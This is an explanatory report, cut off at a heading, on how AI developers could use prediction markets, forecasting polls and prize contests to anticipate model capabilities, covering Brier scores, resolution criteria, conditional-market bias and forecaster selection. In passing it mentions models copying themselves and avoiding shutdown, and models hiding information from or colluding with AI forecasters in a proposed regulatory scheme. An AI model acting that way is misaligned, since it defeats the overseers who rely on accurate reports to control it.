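# Contests, crowd forecasts and internal prediction markets for AI developers

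## The basic ideas behind markets, polls and prize contests

Prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and prize contests gather knowledge from a large group of people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a forecasting tournament, they answer the same questions and the organiser ranks them by accuracy. A prize contest invites open submissions and pays for the best ones. Universities and companies have run forecasting markets since the late 1980s, on subjects from elections to product launches. AI developers (the companies that train the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have reason to take an interest because they need to know what their next models will be able to do and need ideas for making those models safe.

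OpenAI faced the first need on August 7, 2026, when it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Stricter security for research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Part of this was due to a recent security incident rather than Astra, but OpenAI did much of the engineering only after it had evidence that the work was needed.

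A developer would rather make that choice months earlier, when training begins. If it builds the safeguards and the model turns out weaker than feared, its engineers have lost time they could have spent on other work. If it waits and the model turns out strong, it has to stop work until the safeguards are ready.

### Why a test can come too late

Developers track the ability of AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models and compare them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11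 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

Test scores are only a loose guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses test results as proxies for a threshold and takes a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

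Timing is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, but at the Critical level it requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A test at the end of training would come too late for that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers test partly trained versions, which gives them some warning, but safeguards are slow to build. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of safeguards for a threshold it had not yet reached, including layered filters on the model's answers, new rules for buying hardware and physical sweeps of its offices.

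Progress can also jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026. A gain of that size had earlier taken roughly six months. These figures are approximate because they come from reading a graph. A forecast that extended the earlier straight line would have been too low.

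Developers have therefore begun to need explicit forecasts. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict with its techniques how far a model was below a threshold, and that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, asks companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a probability distribution and draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys.

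### Three ways to ask a crowd

Suppose the question is whether a model now in training will score at least 60% on a certain cybersecurity benchmark by June 30.

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if the answer to a question is yes. By convention, observers read a price of 35 cents as a probability of 35%. An engineer who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 15 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The organiser gets a single probability that changes as traders learn more. The price can differ from what most traders believe if a few of them hold most of the money. An internal prediction market is open only to a company's staff and usually runs on play money, with prizes for the best traders.

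In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly instead of trading. The organiser combines these probabilities by formula and scores them once the answer is known. The organiser can therefore see who disagrees and, over time, whose answers deserve more weight. A forecasting tournament also ranks the participants. The Good Judgment Project, whose data *Partial Information Framework* (2015) uses, has recruited thousands of forecasters since 2011 to state probabilities and update them whenever they think the odds have changed.

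A prize contest produces submissions that someone then has to judge, such as a way around a model's safeguards, a harder test or a proposal for a new safeguard. Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, are one example. A developer can use a contest to get a new safeguard and a market to estimate when it will need one, but neither method necessarily does both.

### Why many partly informed people can beat one

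The usual starting point is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that knowledge is scattered among individuals, and that no central planner can collect it all but prices bring it together. In an AI company, for example, one engineer might have watched the training curves, another might know that a data set arrived late, and a third might have tried an early version of the model on real work. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) places Hayek's argument at the root of the field.

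Part of the benefit of averaging guesses is arithmetic. Suppose four engineers guess that a model's benchmark score will be 50, 58, 66 and 74, and the true score is 63. Their average, 62, is off by one point, which is closer than any individual guess. The squared error of the average always equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which here is 81 − 80 = 1. The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the guesses, and for a given level of individual error, it is smaller when the guesses differ more. The best individual guess may still beat the average, but people usually don't know in advance whose guess that will be.

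If all four people instead relied on the same overly optimistic chart, and each guess were 10 points higher, the average would be 72 and miss by nine points. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n people's guesses has an error variance of ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. When individual errors are typically 10 points and uncorrelated, averaging 100 guesses reduces the typical error to 1 point. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten guesses reduces it to 5.7 points, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 5.1.

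Crowds can also pool evidence, which is different from cancelling errors. For example, two engineers might both start by giving an event a 50% chance. One sees the training curves, the other sees an early test, and each moves to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had seen both would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, which loses some of the information. But if both engineers had moved to 70% after reading the same memo, 70% would be right. How forecasts should be combined therefore depends on how much their sources overlap, which an organiser can often only guess.

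Overlap is a serious worry inside a company, where people see the same charts, share managers and eat lunch together. Schwarz reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that in the company's first internal market, people who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated bets. Also, no formula for combining forecasts can recover a fact that nobody in the crowd knows.

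Prize contests benefit from having many entrants for a different reason, which is that the organiser needs only one good entry and can ignore the bad ones. If each of 200 entrants has an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation too fails when people think alike, because 200 entrants who all try the same trick are no more likely to find the flaw than one entrant.

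### Calibration and the Brier score

Paying people for forecasts requires a way to grade the forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) separates two standards, calibration and accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Accuracy is how close each probability came to what happened. It is commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. A lower score means more accurate forecasts.

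If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.3 scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

Calibration alone is a weak test. If half of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09. Calibration is also slow to check. When a forecaster rightly gives ten events a 70% chance each, the number that happen will vary by luck, falling anywhere from five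 to nine more than 90% of the time. A developer that releases a handful of models a year will need many questions about each before it can tell whether its forecasters are any good.

The Brier score has a property that makes it suitable for paying people: stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. With probability p she scores (1 − q)², and otherwise q². Her expected score is

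p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change the last term, and the squared gap between q and p reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

Simpler measures lack this property. Under the unsquared gap, the same forecaster expects a score of 0.42 if she is honest and a better score, 0.30, if she claims certainty, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Even the Brier score encourages honesty only when forecasters care about their expected score. A tournament that rewards only the winner gives them a reason to gamble on bold forecasts.

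Comparisons of markets with polls can depend on how accuracy is measured. *Predicting replicability* (2021) compares prediction markets with surveys on 103 scientific findings that other teams tried to reproduce. The markets predicted 75 of the results correctly and the surveys 68, which the paper treats as similar. The markets did significantly better on absolute error, the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. But market prices were also more extreme, and absolute error favours extreme forecasts whenever they are right more often than wrong, so some of the markets' lead may come from the choice of measure. According to the review of earlier work in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), markets beat the simple average of a poll, but polls beat markets when an algorithm adjusts the combined forecast or when the forecasters work in teams.

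### Where the tools came from

In 1988, the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people traded on election results. Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, quotes Robert Forsythe, one of the founders, recalling fewer than 200 traders and less than $5,000. The markets became the field's best-known test. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* reports that Joyce Berg and colleagues compared them with 964 opinion polls across the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and found the markets closer to the result 74% of the time. The polls asked people how they would vote, so the finding does not show that markets beat prediction polls, which ask people who they think will win.

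The economist Robin Hanson came to the idea independently. *Idea Futures* dates his version to autumn 1988 and acknowledges that others had published similar ones earlier. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions, because academic institutions tended to reward being popular over being right. By then he had tried the idea at Xanadu, a software company owned by Autodesk that was building a forerunner of the web. His account, *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, describes 18 participants and a paper price board on a common-room wall. They began by betting on cold fusion, a claimed method of producing nuclear energy at room temperature, and by May 1990 the price had fallen to 7%.

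A market on the company's own work then replaced it. Traders bet on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before Deng Xiaoping, China's ageing leader, died. The price started at around 70%. Autodesk, the parent company, ended the project by withdrawing its support in 1992, and Deng died before the product was delivered. One miss is little evidence against a 70% forecast, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. It is more telling that, according to a former employee's comment below Hanson's post, all the traders were software developers and none of the active ones knew much about events at Autodesk.

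Other companies were slow to follow. Hewlett-Packard ran a market from 1996 to 1999 that covered about a dozen events and had 10 to 15 active traders, according to the Institute for the Future (IFTF). Google opened a much larger one to its staff in 2005.

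## Choosing a question that a decision depends on

A forecast helps a developer only if it could change what the developer does. An organiser can therefore start from a decision that someone has to make, find out what would lead that person to choose differently, and write a question about it.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a safety team must decide in January whether to build extra safeguards for a model that will finish training in June. Building them early costs $2 million. If the team does not build them and the model crosses a capability threshold, the company loses $10 million. The team estimates the probability of this crossing at 0.15. Not preparing therefore costs 0.15 × $10 million = $1.5 million on average, which is less than $2 million, so the team decides not to build the safeguards early.

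The developer would take the precaution if the chance of the loss were above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected loss equals the cost of the precaution. This threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

Now suppose the team can get a well-calibrated staff forecast before it decides. A quarter of the time the forecast is 0.40, and otherwise it is 0.067, so the average is still 0.15. At 0.40, holding off would cost 4 on average, so the team builds the safeguards and pays 2. At 0.067, the team holds off, at an average cost of 0.67. The forecast therefore cuts the expected cost from 1.5 to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 1.0, which makes it worth 0.5. Perfect foresight would cut the expected cost to 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, so no forecast of this event can be worth more than 1.2 to the team.

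A forecast that never rises above 0.2 is no use for this decision. If it were 0.19 three-quarters of the time and 0.03 otherwise, the team would learn something about the model but would hold off either way. The forecast must also come early enough to act on. If the safeguards take five months to build, even an excellent forecast in May would be too late.

The costs are usually guesses, so it helps to try other values. If the loss were 20, the tipping point would fall to 0.1 and the team would build the safeguards by default, at a cost of 2. The same forecast would save 0.5, this time because the team could skip the work when the probability was below 0.1.

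A forecast is less useful when the decision it would inform is already settled. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company plans as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyberattack ability, so a forecast of whether the next model will reach High could change little in that plan. A forecast of whether it will reach the Critical level could change more, because that level brings in stricter requirements during development.

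### Finding questions that would change someone's mind

One way to find such questions is to interview people about what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The interviewers asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly shift their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions.

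Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question scored well if it had a reasonable chance of changing their minds a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The sample was small, and the forecasters were predicting their own reactions, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. The process was also slow, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A developer could do this in an afternoon by asking its head of security which test result in March would make her hire more people in April.

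*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. One of the best questions for shifting both groups' views was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had mostly not been persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they expected real demonstrations to sway them.

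AI models can propose questions too. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, look for questions that are specific, possible to resolve and informative about a larger question. They measure informativeness by the expected fall in uncertainty:

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Here p is the current probability of the larger event, q is the chance that the smaller question resolves "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the larger event after a "yes" and after a "no". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when the chances are even. By this formula, the safety team's useful forecast (0.40 or 0.067) provides about 0.10 bits. The useless one (0.19 or 0.03) still provides about 0.035 bits, so an organiser who screens questions this way also has to check them against the tipping point.

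Dai and colleagues had eight models write questions related to 293 prediction markets, then measured how far each market's price moved when the model's question resolved. Stronger models wrote more informative questions, but even the best three (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, all since superseded) only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random.

### Four kinds of question

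A question about a benchmark score, such as "Will any model score 60% on this public test by June 30?", is easy to settle, and outsiders can forecast it. But the score may have little to do with the decision the forecast is meant to inform.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament shows how a question can end up far from its purpose. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, commissioned the tournament in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers and economic indicators. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed these for Open Philanthropy.

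The crowd narrowly beat chance. Its average log score, which rewards putting a high probability on what then happens, was 0.701. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible range scores zero, and the site's average for all numerical questions was 2.17. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or attracted weaker forecasters, despite the prize money. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, though every question had at least about 25.

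Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and paper counts. But Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI progress. One was the total computing power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the leading machines did not have the graphics chips that AI developers use. Another was the number of papers in a subfield over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Even a perfect forecast of either number would have been of little use to a developer. Google later ran a staff contest about language models that also used the wrong questions.

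A question about **the next model's result on an internal test** is usually the closest match to a decision about safeguards, because the developer can choose a test that measures the ability it worries about. The answer arrives within months, so forecasters build up a track record. But outsiders know too little about the model and the test to help much, and staff who work on the model can influence both the result and its timing.

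**A threshold crossing** is the event that triggers new safeguards. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document on METR's website, includes estimates of when a developer may reach higher risk tiers. But it is hard to settle whether a crossing has happened. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and build working attacks, without human help, on "many hardened real-world critical systems". People could disagree about what counts as "many" and "hardened".

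OpenAI was still testing Astra when it tightened its controls on the model, so the question "Will Astra reach Critical?" would have had no agreed answer. "Will OpenAI announce by August 31 that it cannot rule out Critical?" would have resolved "yes", but forecasting that announcement partly means forecasting how cautious the company will be. A developer can ask about both the announcement and the test results that would lead to it.

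A developer considering a pause may want to know whether a competitor will release a comparable model in the meantime. Outsiders can forecast this, and public leaderboards offer a ready answer, but they only rank models relative to each other. A model can reach first place because a competitor withdrew a higher-ranked one, and a model's high rank for giving answers people like reveals little about how well it can hack.

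### Writing the resolution criteria

"Will the next model be good at hacking?" names something a safety team cares about, but two honest people could settle it differently. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a question is settled. A usable version might read:

> Will Model X solve at least 60% of the tasks in version 2.1 of the company's network-intrusion test by 5 p.m. on June 30?

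The rules underneath would cover the following points.

- **Model:** The first version of Model X to finish reinforcement learning counts, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests.
- **Attempts:** The model gets ten attempts at each task, with a fixed computing budget and no human help. One success is enough.
- **Judge:** The evaluation team runs the test. A named person who has not traded on the question settles it.
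- **Deadline:** If Model X has not finished training in time for the test, the organiser cancels the question and returns all stakes.
- **Faulty or withdrawn test:** The team drops any faulty tasks and keeps the 60% bar. If it drops more than a tenth of them, or withdraws the test, the organiser cancels the question.

The number of attempts allowed can decide the answer. A model with an independent 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. It could easily pass under this ten-attempt rule but fail if allowed only one.

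Public forecasting sites provide useful examples because their users have good reason to look for gaps in the rules. Several sites have asked who will lead the Arena leaderboard, which ranks AI models by public vote. The rules below come from Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025), Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* and Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*. The time of Polymarket's check comes from a guide by DeFi Rate. Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade for money.

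| Site | Time of check (US Eastern) | Tie-breaks, in order | If the leaderboard changes or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | About 5 p.m., December 12, 2025 | Higher score, more votes | The site gives further instructions |
| Kalshi | 10 a.m. on the chosen date | Higher score, more votes, earlier release | Kalshi can set payouts under its rulebook; later revisions do not count |
| Polymarket | Noon, December 31, 2026 | Higher score, alphabetical order of company names | The market waits for the leaderboard to return, or uses another source if it is gone for good |

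Small differences in these rules can change the outcome of a bet. DeFi Rate warns that someone who takes opposite sides on the two exchanges could lose both bets, because the exchanges make their checks two hours apart and break ties differently. In Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie for first place made every answer resolve "no". Another Kalshi contract resolves "yes" if a company has the top model on any day before a set date. If a company leads in May and falls behind by December, that contract resolves "yes" for it, but one that checks only at the end of the year resolves "no".

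An exchange has to pay someone, so it needs a final tie-break, even one as arbitrary as alphabetical order. A developer running an internal market can instead split the payout and record that the two models tied.

Undefined words cause disputes even over simple questions. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a case in which traders bet more than $47 million on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared in the half-time show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its own terms more narrowly. A question about a hacking test could cause the same dispute if it left "solve" or "without human help" undefined. AI Digest's annual survey of AI forecasts has also had trouble resolving questions.

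A question needs a rule for what happens if no result appears. In Polymarket's *Next xAI Model*, the answer is "no" if the leaderboard still has no score for the model by the end of the seventh day after its release. A low price could therefore mean that traders expect a weak model or a slow leaderboard. An internal organiser would want to separate these possibilities, and can do so by cancelling the question if there is no score by the deadline. But the organiser must also expect the answer to be available in time. Under the checklist for screening questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a question is faulty if the relevant information might come out only after the resolution date. Another item on the checklist is whether more research would change a forecaster's answer, as it would for a contested election but not for a coin flip.

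### Conditional forecasts and their trap

Cancelling a question when Model X is late makes it a conditional forecast, which predicts one event on the assumption that another happens. Developers have good reason to want such forecasts, for example to estimate what a model will score if they train it with ten times the computing power. The organiser runs one market for the large training run and one for the normal run, then cancels the market for the run that doesn't happen.

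The problem is that the company decides how much to spend after seeing early results. Suppose early signs are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, the model will score 80 after a large run and 70 after a normal one. If they are poor, it will score 50 after a large run and 40 after a normal one. The extra computing power adds 10 points either way, but the company chooses the large run 80% of the time when the signs are good and 20% when they are poor.

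If the large run happens, the signs were probably good, and the expected score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. If the normal run happens, the expected score is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46. The two markets would differ by 28 points, nearly three times the real effect of the computing power. This can happen even if the traders haven't seen the early signs, as long as they know that the company will.

Both prices are still correct forecasts. A team planning safeguards in case the large run goes ahead should use 74, because good early signs are part of that case. The manager deciding whether to pay for the run should use 10. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares the problem to observational studies, which can show that two things are correlated without showing that one causes the other. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, provided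 that people treat the prices as one piece of evidence.

Promising to follow the market does not always solve this problem. A market with such a promise is a decision market, which combines conditional markets with a rule for choosing between the options. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. They will win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A instead and they will get their money back.

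A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, ran this as a real market in which traders would learn the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B's price rose to about 90%. The article argues that the set-up is artificial because real decisions rarely come with known odds and a set date for learning the truth. That argument is less reassuring for AI developers, because their training runs do produce test results on a schedule.

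In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased, but attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He would let people with the decision-maker's information trade, announce the decision's timing in advance, and use the prices from just before it. If the timing is uncertain, each round can include the option to wait. In the computing example, the company would open the markets after the early results were in and let people who had seen them trade. The prices would then be 80 and 70 if the results were good, or 50 and 40 if they were poor. This works only if the traders know everything that will affect the decision, which is hard to arrange in a company that keeps its results secret.

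Random assignment removes the bias without requiring that. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organiser returns all the stakes and the company decides as it likes, even by using the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the company decides by flipping a coin. Traders then have to forecast the effect of the choice itself, because the company's reasons can't influence the coin flip.

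Traders have little reason to research bets that count only one time in 20. *Replication Markets* (2020), on forecasting which scientific findings will hold up when other teams repeat the work, describes a way to make up for this. If each study has a 5% chance of a repeat test, the organiser multiplies the payoffs for the chosen studies by 20, so the expected reward matches that of an ordinary market. The random choice can also be weighted towards the better options. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always choosing the top-priced option can give forecasters a reason to misreport, and a rule that usually chooses it but sometimes chooses another can remove that reason. Without such a rule, a trader might profit by steering the company towards a worse choice, a result that *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits to Othman and Sandholm.

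Randomising is reasonable when a developer is choosing among dozens of small training experiments. It is much harder to justify for a flagship training run, and reckless for the safeguards on a dangerous model. For those decisions, a developer can instead ask one question for the case where early signs are good and another for the case where they are poor. In the example, this would recover the 10-point effect, but it fails if something other than the early signs also influences the choice.

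### Forecasts as regulatory triggers

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that governments attach legal consequences to forecasts. A government agency or an outside body would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans continued. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Regulators could then act before a model had shown a dangerous ability in tests.

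Abaluck requires every forecast to specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population and the role that the model played. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 for general use before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing factor. GPT-7's contribution could be very hard to establish after a real outbreak.

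The example also runs into the conditional trap. A company might release a model without those safeguards because its tests were reassuring, or because it was careless, and either reason would shift the forecast, regardless of what the safeguards could do. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally compare the risk with and without a particular rule, but he argues that such forecasts would depend too heavily on the rule's details, and that a conditional forecast can at least show that some action is needed.

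He also leaves open what level of risk should trigger action. He thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require it, but much lower risks might too. The tipping point from the safety team's example offers some guidance. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a pause that prevented it, the pause would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%. However, people disagree enormously about how bad each would be.

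Developers or the models themselves might hide information from the AI forecasters, and the models might also collude with the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits, penalties for concealment and a mix of forecasters whose identities the developers do not know. In a laboratory experiment with prediction markets, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that when managers merely suspected manipulation, they trusted the market less and made worse decisions.

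The forecasts would also need a track record, and disasters are too rare to provide one. Abaluck would test the system on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents, and compare it with human forecasters before any regulator relied on it. But a forecaster could predict release dates very well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

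## Choosing the forecasters

Once a developer has a usable question, it has to decide whom to ask. It can turn to superforecasters, subject specialists, its own staff or the general public. (AI systems can forecast too, at much lower cost.)

| Group | What they know | What they cost | What they tend to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | How often events of a given kind happen | Fees, and time to learn the subject | They have expected too little change in AI |
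| Subject specialists | How the technology or the laboratory work functions | Fees, and a long search for people willing to take part | They can expect too much change, and overrate beginners |
| The developer's staff | Training curves, early tests and schedules | Working hours | They may be optimistic or have a stake in the answer |
| The public | Published results | Little per person | Their errors are larger on average |

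A superforecaster is usually someone who finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or did very well on the website Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters' track records come mainly from questions about world politics. Specialists can be hard to recruit. For a survey of technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) got replies from about 2% of the people it emailed, a rate at which 30 replies take about 1,500 emails. The respondents it paid received $200 on average.

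### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some questions covered the next few years and others ran to 2100. The institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, it could score the forecasts on 38 of the questions.

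The AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
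| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did. That is a clear advantage, but the results are not independent tests, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. Anyone who misjudged the pace of improvement was likely to misjudge all four.

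Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores were spread), which was not statistically significant.

One reason is that specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

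The mix of questions also helped narrow the gaps between scores. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecaster can do well on these by assuming that little will change. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed little change and one that extended the current trend.

General forecasting skill therefore seems to consist partly of a cautious habit of starting from how often things change and moving away from that rate only with good reason. The habit works on most questions but can fail when a field speeds up. Even so, participants in both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

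For an organiser on a budget, combining several people's forecasts mattered more than choosing between the two groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement more than five times the gap between the groups. However, the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament is less useful for questions about catastrophes. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so a developer cannot use a good record on benchmarks to decide whose estimate of a disaster to trust. An earlier review in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) leaned towards superforecasters on such questions but called the evidence scant. Specialists' answers can also be unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers,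 acknowledges that its respondents had no known skill at forecasting in general and that their answers changed substantially with how a question was framed.

### A gap that has since narrowed

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public every month. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median specialist predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment below the article points out that this section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The jump was real, but solving a few more or fewer problems could have changed whether a forecast was good or bad.

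In that survey, specialists still tended to expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, this had reversed on at least one important question. The panel forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median specialist 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

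The panel also forecast the length of the longest tasks a model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, specialists 3.4 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

Superforecasters also raised their ratings of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as specialists did. Among people who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 on a scale that runs up to 10, and the specialists' rose by 0.20. A developer that adjusts superforecasters' answers upwards because of their record from 2022 could now end up with forecasts that are too high.

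### Passing a test and helping a person

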